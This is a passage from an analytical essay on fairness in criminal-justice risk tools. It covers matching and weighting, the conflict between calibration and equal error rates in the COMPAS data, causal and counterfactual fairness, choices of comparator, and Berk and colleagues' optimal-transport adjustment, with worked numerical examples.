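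He also shows that these choices are implicit in common methods. Some adjust for every covariate, which treats low education as an acceptable reason for poor health, while others adjust for none. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) makes the choice explicit. It offers some fairness measures that match people on "fair features" and others that don't, and treats choosing between them as choosing a fairness stance. The moral case for matching is close to a principle in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023), which holds that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects.

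Weighting on age alone also changes other covariates, because each weight applies to all of a person's characteristics. Suppose that 30% of A's younger members and 60% of its older members have at least two prior arrests, compared with 20% and 50% in B. Overall, the shares are 48% in A and 44% in B. Weighting A to match B's ages raises A's share to 54%, because B is older and older defendants have had more time to acquire a record. The gap therefore grows from 4 points to 10. It was smaller before weighting because A's younger membership partly offset its higher share at each age.

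The opposite can happen with a covariate that is more common among the young. If half of the younger defendants and a fifth of the older ones in each group are unemployed, the unemployment rates are 32% in A and 26% in B, and the age weights bring A's rate down to 26%. Adjusting for age therefore also adjusts for the difference in unemployment, even if the auditor meant to disallow it. The auditor can find such changes by checking the balance of the disallowed covariates before and after weighting, but must then judge whether to accept them.

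### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Matching might also resolve the conflict between fairness criteria that fueled the COMPAS dispute. For a tool with a yes-or-no output, calibration means that the same share of flagged defendants are rearrested in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, $v$. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and $t$ the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged.

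Among $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $ptN$. They make up a share $v$ of everyone it flags, so it must also flag $ptN(1-v)/v$ people whom police don't rearrest. There are $(1-p)N$ people in the group whom police don't rearrest, so the false positive rate is

$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times t.$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the invented table in the first section, the base rates are 18% and 26%, and $v$ is 50% in both groups. If the tool flagged 56% of the rearrested people in each group, the false positive rates would be about 12% and 20%. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) credits Alexandra Chouldechova with pointing out this conflict in 2017, and notes that it disappears if the criteria don't require equal false positive rates.

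Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016. As *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) states it, both criteria can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that many models come close to meeting all the criteria if small differences are acceptable and the base rates differ only moderately. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) offers an algorithm that lets its user decide how much weight to give each criterion. Replacing calibration with a weaker condition doesn't necessarily help. One such condition, "base rate tracking", requires only that the difference between two groups' average risk scores equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that it too conflicts with equal error rates except in trivial cases.

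Equal base rates do not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose that half of group A has a 10% risk of rearrest and half has a 30% risk, while everyone in group B has a 20% risk. Both base rates are 20%. A tool that estimates every risk correctly and flags anyone above 25% will flag half of A and nobody in B. Its false positive rate will be 44% in A and zero in B. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* argues on similar grounds that a fair algorithm can violate error-rate criteria even when base rates are equal.

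### Beigang's proposal

*Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) proposes applying both criteria, equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, to matched groups. Suppose that matching has given the two groups exactly the same distribution of covariates, and that people with the same covariates have the same chance of rearrest and the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group. Then every combination of forecast and outcome is equally common in both groups. Their base rates, error rates and positive predictive values must therefore be equal, so the two criteria no longer conflict.

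This reasoning is valid, but it requires that the groups overlap and that the matching cover every difference between them that affects rearrest. If the auditor leaves out prior record because uneven policing may have lengthened it, the matched groups will probably still have different base rates, and the conflict will return. The proposal therefore works best for someone willing to treat all the important predictors as allowable.

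Matching also makes the test easy to pass. As with conditional statistical parity, a tool passes automatically if the matching covers every input it uses, even if the tool is a crude rule that flags everyone under 25. An auditor can use the matched criteria to detect a tool that uses race directly or uses a covariate missing from the match, but not one that gives too much weight to a matched covariate.

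Matching can make calibration and equal error rates compatible, but a tool can still meet one and fail the other. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) draws the stronger conclusion that with perfect matching, an unfair tool would fail both to the same extent, but this doesn't follow. If two matched groups each have 100 people, all with a 20% risk of rearrest, a tool might flag 20 people in group A and 10 in group B at random. If police then rearrest 20% of the flagged people and 20% of the others in each group, calibration holds, but the false positive rates are 20% in A and 10% in B. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proves a general version of this result. When base rates are equal and forecasts mean the same thing in both groups, any gap in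 error rates is as large as the gap in forecasts, with both measured in units of information.

### Matching Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data

Honenberger and colleagues tested the proposal on the Broward County data. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a forecast of rearrest. For one matched sample, they randomly selected pairs of Black and White defendants with the same sex, age, number of priors and charge. For another, they matched on sex, charge, and broad categories of age (ProPublica's three bands) and priors (none, one, more than one). They also looked separately at people charged with battery, deleting records at random until the groups had equal numbers in each combination of sex, age category and priors category.

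| Sample | Records | No priors | Gap in forecasts (points) | Gap in false positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, unmatched | 8,732 | 29% | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| Matched exactly | 2,000 | 51% | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Matched in broad categories | 2,000 | 16% | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Battery, unmatched | 1,366 | 48% | 20.2 | 16.1 |
| Battery, matched by deletion | 1,052 | 50% | 13.7 | 11.1 |

Exact matching on sex, age, priors and charge reduced the gap from 24.1 to 9.1 points, but the 15-point drop can't all be attributed to those variables, because matching also changed the population being compared. Thousands of defendants have no priors, so they are easy to match, while someone with 11 priors may have no exact counterpart. As a result, the share with no priors rose from 29% to 51%, and the share under 25 from 21% to 38%.

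Such changes matter because the gap differs between kinds of defendants. Without any matching on age or record, it was 15.1 points for theft-related charges and 30.0 for drug-related charges. A sample with a different mix of defendants could therefore have a different gap even if the matching had explained none of the original gap. The samples of 2,000 also reused records, up to seven times in the exact match and ten in the broad one, so each contains fewer than 2,000 separate records. One unusual defendant can therefore have a large influence on the result. Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using either sample.

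The battery comparison is more trustworthy, because it reused no records and barely changed the share with no priors. Matching reduced the gap by about a third, from 20.2 points to 13.7. With 526 records from each group, the margin of error for the 13.7 figure is, by a rough calculation, about 6 points either way. The matching also used broad categories, so a defendant with two priors could count as a match for one with 20. For theft-related charges, where the researchers added records instead of deleting them, the gap fell from 15.1 points to 8.3.

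Black defendants had a higher false positive rate in every sample. Honenberger and colleagues take this as stronger evidence that COMPAS is unfair by that standard, but differing base rates could also explain it. The published rates imply that police rearrested about 40% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants in the full data, and about 29% and 24% in the exactly matched sample. Because the base rates still differed after matching, Beigang's conditions did not hold. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 40% and flagged 55% of rearrested people in both matched groups, the formula above would give false positive rates about 9 points apart, compared with the actual difference of 8.4 points.

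The gap in false positive rates that remains after matching is about what a calibrated score would produce, given the remaining gap in rearrests. This result doesn't show whether the gap in rearrests reflects behavior, policing or something the matching left out, such as income. Honenberger and colleagues add that if racial profiling lengthened Black defendants' records, matching on priors will understate the unfairness.

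They also report that matching brought the two criteria closer together. They added the groups' differences in true and false positive rates and subtracted the difference in positive predictive values, and the result fell from 37 points to 11. But all of these differences shrank, which would by itself make the result smaller. In the exactly matched sample, the combined error-rate difference was still more than five times the difference in positive predictive values.

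### Newer tests

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) used nearest-neighbor matching to pair each prisoner in the protected racial group with the closest prisoner in the other group by Mahalanobis distance, then compared four models' forecasts within the pairs. McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same forecast, showed that all four models favored one group more often than chance would allow.

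A significant result shows that the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but in a large sample even a small imbalance can be significant. The nearest neighbor may also not be a close match. If the closest available White prisoners tend to be slightly older than their Black counterparts, an accurate model will favor them slightly more often, and the test will count this as a violation.

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favorable result. They used what they call propensity score matching on COMPAS and five other datasets, and the gap in forecasts between matched groups fell to zero in every comparison. For race in COMPAS, the difference in true positive rates fell by 56%, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates fell by 17%.

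The method itself probably produced the zero gap. A propensity score should predict group membership, but the published algorithm fits it to the outcome, which for COMPAS is whether the person reoffended. Pairing people with similar predicted outcomes will tend to produce equal forecasts even if their ages and records differ. Fitting the score to the outcome also breaks Stuart's rule against using outcomes to choose matches.

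Peng and colleagues treat matched people as free from discrimination by the model and unmatched people as possibly discriminated against. They then set different thresholds by group for the unmatched people. But a defendant can lack a match because few people in the other group resemble them. In one test on census income data, only 19% of cases had a match.

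## Causal models of race and the choice of comparator

Matching treats age and prior record alike, as columns an auditor can include or leave out, even though race can affect a person's record but not their age. With a causal model, an auditor can state such assumptions and work out their consequences.

### A causal graph of a risk forecast

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. For a tool that uses only age and prior record, a plausible graph has these arrows:

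- from race to policing, if officers patrol one group's neighborhoods more heavily
- from policing to prior record and to rearrest, since both consist of arrests
- from age to prior record, because older people have had more time to acquire one, and from age to rearrest
- from age and prior record to the forecast, because the tool uses both

A person's actual behavior also affects their record and their chance of rearrest, but court data rarely include it. No arrow runs directly from race to the forecast, because the tool doesn't use race, and none runs from race to age.

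Race and age can still be associated. One group may be younger because its families migrated more recently or had more children. That history is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. It affects the forecast through age, so analysts can remove its influence by adjusting for age. They usually call age itself the confounder. They call the part of a gap that arises this way "spurious", which means only that race did not cause it.

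Prior record is a mediator between race and the forecast, because race affects policing, policing affects the record, and the record affects the forecast. Adjusting for prior record therefore removes part of race's effect on the forecast, whereas adjusting for age removes a difference that race did not cause.

But risk data include only people whom police arrested, and both age and race (through policing) affect who those people are. Because of this selection, adjusting for age hid an effect of policing in the earlier example of extra arrests among group A's under-25s.

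Selection can also hide discrimination from someone who compares error rates. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes prosecutors who bring weak cases against Black defendants but only strong cases against White defendants, and juries that convict Black defendants more readily on the same evidence. Suppose juries convict 20% of innocent White defendants when the evidence looks strong and 5% when it looks weak, compared with 30% and 10% of innocent Black defendants. If all the innocent White defendants face strong-looking evidence but only half of the innocent Black defendants do, juries will convict 20% of the innocent defendants in each group, because the weaker cases brought against Black defendants offset the juries' bias against them.

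### Total, direct and path-specific effects

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, all aged 20, and 500 in each group once committed a drug offense. Police patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily, so they arrested 300 of these people in group A and 100 in group B. Nobody else has an arrest record. A tool predicts that everyone with a prior arrest will be rearrested, so it predicts rearrest for 30% of group A and 10% of group B.

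An auditor who adjusts for prior arrests will find no gap, since the tool flags everyone with a prior arrest in both groups and nobody without one. Yet the groups are the same age and behaved the same way. Policing produced the whole gap of 20 percentage points, which the adjustment hides.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use standard definitions that keep the two findings apart. Write $\hat{Y}(A)$ for the forecast a person would get as a member of group A, and $M(B)$ for the record they would have as a member of group B. The total effect of group membership is then the sum of a direct and an indirect effect:

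$$\underbrace{E[\hat{Y}(A)]-E[\hat{Y}(B)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{E[\hat{Y}(A,M(B))]-E[\hat{Y}(B)]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{E[\hat{Y}(A)]-E[\hat{Y}(A,M(B))]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The term $\hat{Y}(A,M(B))$ is the forecast for someone who belongs to group A but has the record they would have had in group B. In the example, the tool would flag 10% of such people, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect accounts for the entire total effect of 20 points. The auditor who adjusted for prior record measured the direct effect.

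A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that runs along one chosen route through the graph. Suppose poverty and segregation had led 600 members of group A, instead of 500, to commit the drug offense. Police would have arrested 360 of them, and the gap would be 26 points. Race now affects the record through both policing and conduct. If group A had group B's conduct, unequal policing would produce a gap of 20 points, and if it had group B's policing, unequal conduct would produce a gap of 2 points. The other 4 points arise only because group A has both more offenders and a higher arrest rate among them. As with age, the share attributed to each cause depends on the baseline.

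An auditor could not get these figures from court data, which would show only that 36% of group A and 10% of group B have a record. Those percentages could also arise if 500 people in each group had offended and police had caught 72% of the offenders in group A. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs outside information, such as anonymous surveys of drug use. Nabi and Shpitser criticize researchers who delete inconvenient arrows from a causal graph until they can calculate the effect they want. When predicting rearrest, Nabi and Shpitser would rather report failure than make a correction that preserves discrimination.

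### Counterfactual fairness

One way to judge the forecasts is to allow race no effect on them at all. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a forecast fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a member of group A with covariates $x$, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow A}=y\mid X=x,\,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow B}=y\mid X=x,\,G=A),$$

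where $G\leftarrow B$ means setting the person's group to B and letting everything that depends on it change. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's hidden characteristics from what the data show, change the group, and recalculate the covariates and the forecast.

Consider a member of group A with a prior arrest, in the version of the example where both groups behaved alike. His record shows that he committed the drug offense, and the causal model holds that fact fixed. Under group B's policing, officers would have arrested one in five people who committed the offense, instead of three in five. If everyone caught under B's policing would also be caught under A's, his chance of having a record in group B is one in three. If being caught under one group's policing is independent of being caught under the other's, the chance is one in five, and other assumptions bring it down to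 zero. The tool is not counterfactually fair, because it flags him with certainty but would have flagged him with a chance of at most one in three had he belonged to group B.

No data can determine which of these figures is right, because nobody can be observed in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable.

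A forecast is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that race doesn't affect, such as age. Few covariates qualify, so Kusner and colleagues suggest also estimating hidden characteristics that race doesn't affect. In the example, the hidden characteristic is whether someone committed the drug offense. Everyone with an arrest committed it, as did 200 of the 700 people without an arrest in group A (29%) and 400 of the 900 in group B (44%). A clean record is therefore better evidence of innocence in group A. With these probabilities as scores, both groups average 50%. But the developer must use race to calculate the scores, and they still fall short of exact counterfactual fairness because they depend on whether police happened to catch someone.

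This kind of fairness makes predictions somewhat less accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted law students' first-year grades, the typical error was 0.873 using every covariate, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 with two versions of their method.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies prediction parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with prediction parity counterfactually fair. The first claim holds if every variable that race does not affect is also statistically independent of race. Race does not affect age, but the two are correlated when one group is younger. A tool that uses only age is then counterfactually fair but flags a larger share of the younger group.

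Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any forecast with prediction parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and makes the forecast counterfactually unfair. In an extreme case, half of each group are men, and a tool flags group A's men and group B's women. The tool flags equal shares of the two groups, but every person would have received the opposite forecast in the other group.

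### Accepting some effects of race

Most people who would let a court consider prior convictions accept some indirect effects of race. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if race affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A forecast shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path leads from race to the forecast without passing through a resolving variable. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate after adjustment for department. Anyone who accepts the choice of department as resolving will find no discrimination against women on that path.

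In the policing example, the tool passes if prior record is a resolving variable and fails otherwise. Age doesn't have to be a resolving variable, because no path leads from race through age to the forecast. A tool that uses only age therefore passes even when there are no resolving variables, though it may violate prediction parity. So an auditor's list of allowable covariates can include age because race did not cause it, and prior record because someone has decided to accept how race affected it.

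Kilbertus and colleagues call an approach skeptical if it treats every path from race to the prediction as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. A benevolent approach objects only to paths through a proxy, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. In a risk tool, zip code is an obvious candidate for a proxy. If race affects a covariate and nobody has argued about whether it is a proxy or a resolving variable, the skeptical approach treats it as suspect and the benevolent approach allows it.

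They also prove that statistics alone can't generally determine whether a forecast shows unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal models that have the same resolving variable and generate identical data on group, covariates, outcomes and the most accurate forecasts. The forecast shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them. An auditor who has only the data can't tell which model is correct, however large the sample.

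Nabi and Shpitser judge whole causal paths instead of single variables. If a construction company tests applicants' strength, they suggest, it is fair for sex to affect the hiring decision through the test, but not through the number of children an applicant has. For the COMPAS data, they assumed for illustration that prior convictions were a fair reason for different forecasts, so only the direct path from race counted as discrimination. In a model of actual rearrests, changing race from White to Black along that path multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.3. When they constrained this odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, the model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

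They also approximated COMPAS itself, using age, gender and prior convictions but not race, and reported a ratio of 2.1, which they called severely discriminatory. That figure applies to their approximation, not to COMPAS, whose formula they didn't have. It is also hard to interpret, because any rule that uses only those covariates makes the same forecast for two people who differ only in race.

As in the earlier COMPAS estimates, whether an effect counts as "direct" depends on which covariates the data include. In the graph that *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) suggests for the COMPAS data, the direct arrow from race to the outcome stands for the influence of neighborhood, which the data lack. If the data included neighborhood, the same effect would count as indirect. Researchers also use "bias" for quite different parts of the graph. *Partial Identification Approach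 to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports racial bias in COMPAS scores through a spurious path, meaning one where race is not the cause. If age accounts for such a path, many people would not call the result bias.

### Two comparators for one defendant

Courts usually assess discrimination claims by comparing the complainant with a real or hypothetical person, called a comparator. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. An article in Phenomenal World (2019) traces how this test influenced Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal modeling, and questions whether it is the right moral theory of discrimination.

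*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) points out that holding "everything else the same" is only one way to build a comparator. It imagines Clara, a researcher whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike also published 12 papers and was denied tenure, so comparing Clara with him shows no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and mothers tend to lose more research time to childcare than fathers do. Vincent published 18 papers and got tenure. If Clara would have published 18 papers as a man, Vincent is the better comparator.

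They call Mike a *ceteris paribus* comparator, meaning that all else is equal, and Vincent a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, meaning that whatever the protected trait affected changes along with it. The member of group A with a prior drug arrest has both kinds of comparator too:

| | Defendant | All else equal | Effects of race also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | B | B |
| Age | 20 | 20 | 20 |
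| Past drug offense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior arrest | Yes | Yes | At most a 1 in 3 chance |
| Forecast of rearrest | Yes | Yes | At most a 1 in 3 chance |

The tool flags a 20-year-old man in group A because of his record. If his comparator is a man in group B with the same record, he has no complaint, because the tool flags anyone with that record. He does have a complaint if the comparator instead has the record he would have had under the policing group B receives. Both comparators are 20, even if group B as a whole is older, because his race did not determine his age.

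The second comparator becomes harder to accept if race also affected conduct. In the version where poverty led 600 members of group A to offend instead of 500, this defendant might never have committed the drug offense as a member of group B. Under Álvarez and Ruggieri's definition, the comparator should reflect that difference in conduct too. A judge might ignore an arrest that police would not have made in another neighborhood, but not an offense that the defendant committed. Clara's case is similar, since Vincent gets credit for papers that she never wrote.

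The choice of comparator can greatly change an audit's results. Álvarez and Ruggieri tested a simulated law school that admitted applicants on grades and test scores alone. They compared each applicant's 50 nearest neighbors in the protected group with the comparator's 50 nearest neighbors outside it. When the comparator had the same grades and scores as the applicant, they found 61 possible cases of racial discrimination among about 3,500 non-White applicants. When they adjusted the comparator's grades and scores for the estimated effects of race, they found 337. For sex, the figures were 229 and 253. The extra racial cases come from a model that attributes the groups' average differences in grades and scores to race, so they are not evidence that the school treated applicants with the same grades and scores differently. Álvarez and Ruggieri regard the choice of comparator as a moral statement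 about who counts as similar, and they don't say that either one is always right.

### Causal equal protection

A rule for choosing between the comparators would have to justify holding age fixed while other covariates change. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* develops such a rule from two cases. In the first, a tool predicts crime from age. Muslims are younger than Christians in one country because most immigrants there are Muslim, and Christians are younger in another because most immigrants there are Christian. The tool wrongly flags more Muslims in the first country and more Christians in the second, but it seems odd to call the same tool biased against both. In the second case, a tool predicts crime from income in a society where employers discriminate against a minority. People with equal incomes get equal forecasts, but the tool seems unfair to the minority.

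It seems right to compare people of the same age, but wrong to compare only people with the same income. According to the paper, this is because minority status affects income, while religion doesn't affect age. Its principle, causal equal protection, is that nobody should face a higher risk of being wrongly classified because of a protected characteristic. To apply it, an auditor changes the characteristic, lets everything it affects change too, and holds the rest fixed, including whether the person actually goes on to offend.

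Suppose the 20-year-old with the drug arrest is never rearrested. The tool was wrong about him, but if he had belonged to group B, the chance of this mistake would have been at most one in three. That difference violates the principle. A tool that flagged him only for being 20 would not violate it, because it would have made the same mistake in either group.

This principle is stricter than approaches that let people accept some causal paths. The paper considers a group whose members earn less only because their culture values other things more than money. No injustice produced the difference in income, but using income to predict crime would still expose them to more false alarms because of their race, which the paper calls unfair. The principle would also stop a tool from counting men's longer records, as would the earlier rule that a court must ignore whatever results from a protected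 trait. That result is hard to avoid without asking, as Kilbertus and colleagues do, which effects of a trait are acceptable.

The principle more readily allows evidence that the crime itself produces, which the paper calls diagnostic. If poverty makes members of one group more likely to shoot someone, more of them will have a matching bullet at home, but an innocent member faces no extra risk of conviction unless the group's innocent members are also more likely to own guns. In that case, a court can give the match less weight. A prior record, by contrast, is predictive evidence. It exists before the outcome and is the same whether or not the person offends again, so holding the outcome fixed doesn't protect the innocent members of a heavily policed group.

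### Would the evidence still work in a just society?

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) starts with two ways of sending out police patrols. One algorithm uses past crime data to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. If violent crime is concentrated in minority neighborhoods, both send more officers there, and innocent residents of those neighborhoods bear more of the mistaken stops. Race affects both outputs through the history that concentrated the crime, so both fail a test that forbids any effect of race, even though the camera system seems less unfair.

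Loi and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether each kind of evidence would still be informative without structural injustice. An auditor first identifies why the evidence predicts the outcome. If an unjust process is part of the reason, the auditor asks whether the evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar world without that process. In a city that had never had segregation, cameras would still show who was at a crime scene, but past crime locations would be much less informative, except in places such as busy train stations, where crowds attract thieves in any society.

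When evidence fails this test, officials should be more cautious about using it to punish or detain people, but the case for using it to help people is stronger. For example, a forecast that depends on a neighborhood's history of disinvestment is a good reason to improve street lighting there, but not to make more police stops.

Loi and colleagues say that whether prior record passes depends on why it predicts crime. If people reoffend because they are still exposed to unjust conditions, or if records mostly reflect discriminatory policing, the record fails. They suggest that its link with future crime "could well disappear" in a society without racial discrimination. That seems too strong, because some people would presumably still offend repeatedly in such a society, and their records would still predict further offences.

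In the policing example, an arrest under equal policing would still show that someone had committed a drug offense. If drug offenders tend to offend again for reasons unrelated to injustice, prior arrest passes Loi and colleagues' test, which is whether the record would still be informative without the injustice. The forecast still fails counterfactual fairness and causal equal protection, because those criteria depend on whether the defendant would still have the record. Loi and colleagues give a similar example about diabetes. Injustice may have given a patient the disease, but a doctor may take the disease into account if it makes a drug less effective in anyone's body.

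They are also too quick to group the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with COMPAS as a tool that draws on factors such as address and employment, since the PSA uses neither. Age probably passes their test because many societies have similar age-crime curves, so whether the PSA passes depends largely on its use of defendants' criminal records.

### Is race the kind of thing that can be a cause?

All the methods that change a defendant's group assume that the change makes sense. As *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains, the usual test compares how someone fared with how they would have fared if their race, and only their race, had been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this test rests on a mistaken idea of what race is.

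Kohler-Hausmann argues that slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs and housing created the racial categories Americans now use, and that those categories still shape people's lives. If so, changing race while keeping everything else the same changes only its outward signs, such as skin color. This objection is different from the practical one that nobody can change a person's race. The paper's title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how people treat a White man, and researchers do something similar when they send employers identical résumés under different names. She concludes that recognizing discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that no measured effect of race can replace them.

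The objection is most damaging to the comparator that holds all else equal, because a White man with the same record may have led a very different life. Letting the record change along with race answers part of the objection, and Álvarez and Ruggieri present their second comparator as a reply to Kohler-Hausmann. But a 2019 article in Phenomenal World observes that path-specific methods still switch race between Black and White at the top of a diagram and trace the consequences downward. These methods still treat race as separate from the conditions below it.

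Others defend the view that race is a cause. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that the standard argument against this view has two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race has effects. Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible alone even if all of them together are not. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes a similar proposal by Sen and Wasow, who treat race as a cluster of components that researchers can vary separately.

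Greiner and Rubin propose varying the decision maker's perception of race instead. A researcher might give prosecutors case files that differ only in the defendant's race and compare the charges. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that a prosecutor who perceives someone as Black may also form beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. Researchers who control for criminal record to compare "similarly situated" defendants must then assume either that perceiving race involves no such beliefs, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible, or that acting on those beliefs isn't discrimination, which is a moral claim. They want researchers to state and defend these assumptions, not to abandon empirical tests.

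Perceived race is of little direct use in analyzing a risk tool, because a tool that never receives a defendant's race gives the same forecast whatever race someone writes on the file. The idea applies better to the officers whose stops and arrests produced the record.

A counterfactual can also change a policy and leave race fixed. Loi and colleagues answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection by imagining a world without redlining (the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighborhoods) instead of a person of another race. The central calculation in the policing example only replaces an arrest rate of three in five with a rate of one in five, so nobody has to imagine the defendant as a member of group B. In a real city, an auditor could ask how many prior arrests defendants would have if police had patrolled every neighborhood equally.

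A critic could extend the objection to policies, since removing segregation from history would change almost everything else. Loi and colleagues answer that some mechanisms, such as a camera's optics, would clearly stay the same, and that reasonable confidence about the others is enough. That confidence is easier to justify for a single patrol policy than for the whole history of segregation. Without segregation, many of the defendants would have grown up somewhere else, and some would never have been born.

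## Adjusting the forecasts with optimal transport

Optimal transport, unlike the causal comparators in the previous section, does not require a model of what race affects. It changes the recorded covariates of one group as little as possible so that their distribution matches the other group's. This gives each defendant in the first group a substitute record that a tool can use to issue a new forecast, whereas matching and weighting only change how much each defendant counts in a comparison. Berk and colleagues tried optimal transport on Black defendants in their arraignment study.

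### A five-point example

Berk and colleagues explain transport with two sets of five numbers. Members of one group have the values 6, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and members of the other have 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30. A transport map sends each value in the first set to a different value in the second. They compare two such maps:

| Starting value | First map | Squared change | Second map | Squared change |
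|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 36 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Mean | | 9 | | 12.2 |

Both maps reproduce the second set exactly. The first map is optimal because its mean squared change is 9, compared with 12.2 for the second map, even though it changes three values and the second map changes only two. Squaring gives more weight to large changes, and the second map changes one person's value by 6. If we used the mean absolute change instead, the two maps would tie at 2.2.

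In general, write $X$ for the covariates of a random member of the first group and $Q$ for the second group's distribution. The optimal map is

$$T^*=\underset{T:\;T(X)\sim Q}{\arg\min}\;E\,\lVert X-T(X)\rVert^2,$$

which has the smallest mean squared change of all the maps that turn the first distribution into the second.

With a single covariate, the optimal map pairs people by rank, matching the lowest in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on. With several covariates there is no single ranking, so a computer searches for the way to assign members of one group to members of the other that minimizes the total difference between them. Units matter again here, because the study's pseudocode adds up squared differences without rescaling them, so a difference of ten prior arrests counts the same as a difference of ten years of age.

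### The road to the arraignment study

*Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) introduced the idea of treating Black defendants as if they were White. Berk and Elzarka wanted a tool that enough people would accept, and did not promise that it would be fair. They reasoned that if White defendants enjoy a privilege, a tool could extend it to everyone, so they trained an algorithm on White defendants only and applied it to both groups. Their data covered 300,000 people arraigned between 2007 and mid-2015.

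When trained on all defendants, the algorithm forecast a violent arrest for 12% of each group. When trained on White defendants only, it forecast one for 9% of White and 16% of Black defendants. Training only on White defendants was supposed to prevent this disparity but seems to have created it.

But the tables behind the first result are poor evidence that ordinary training gives equal forecasts. They put the rates of arrest for violence at 10.1% for White defendants and 10.4% for Black defendants, but elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 7% and 11%, with 10% for the whole sample. Splitting the whole sample at random would produce figures like those in the tables, so the tables may not separate the groups correctly.

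Berk and Elzarka then tried to reduce the 16% figure. They replaced Black defendants' counts of serious prior arrests with their square roots, but the figure rose to 21%. They attributed the increase to the mismatch between the altered counts and the counts used to train the algorithm. Next, they gave violent arrests less weight in the White training data. The forecasts fell to 3% for White defendants and 5% for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points. By the counts in their tables, though, the Black rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 times the White rate.

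Altering only one kind of covariate may produce defendant profiles unlike any in the training data. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, used weighting to adjust all the covariates together. Their statistical guarantee holds only if Black and White defendants with the same covariates have the same chance of arrest, an assumption they call implausible. The arraignment study, like them, trained only on White defendants, but it used optimal transport instead of weighting.

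### What the arraignment study did

The sample is the 300,000 people at arraignment described earlier, all of whom magistrates had released, and the outcome is a violent arrest within 21 months. Berk and colleagues split the sample at random into training and test halves and divided each half by race, leaving at least 40,000 people in every part. They then trained a gradient boosting algorithm, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the White training data alone, using the 21 covariates that remained after the exclusions described earlier.

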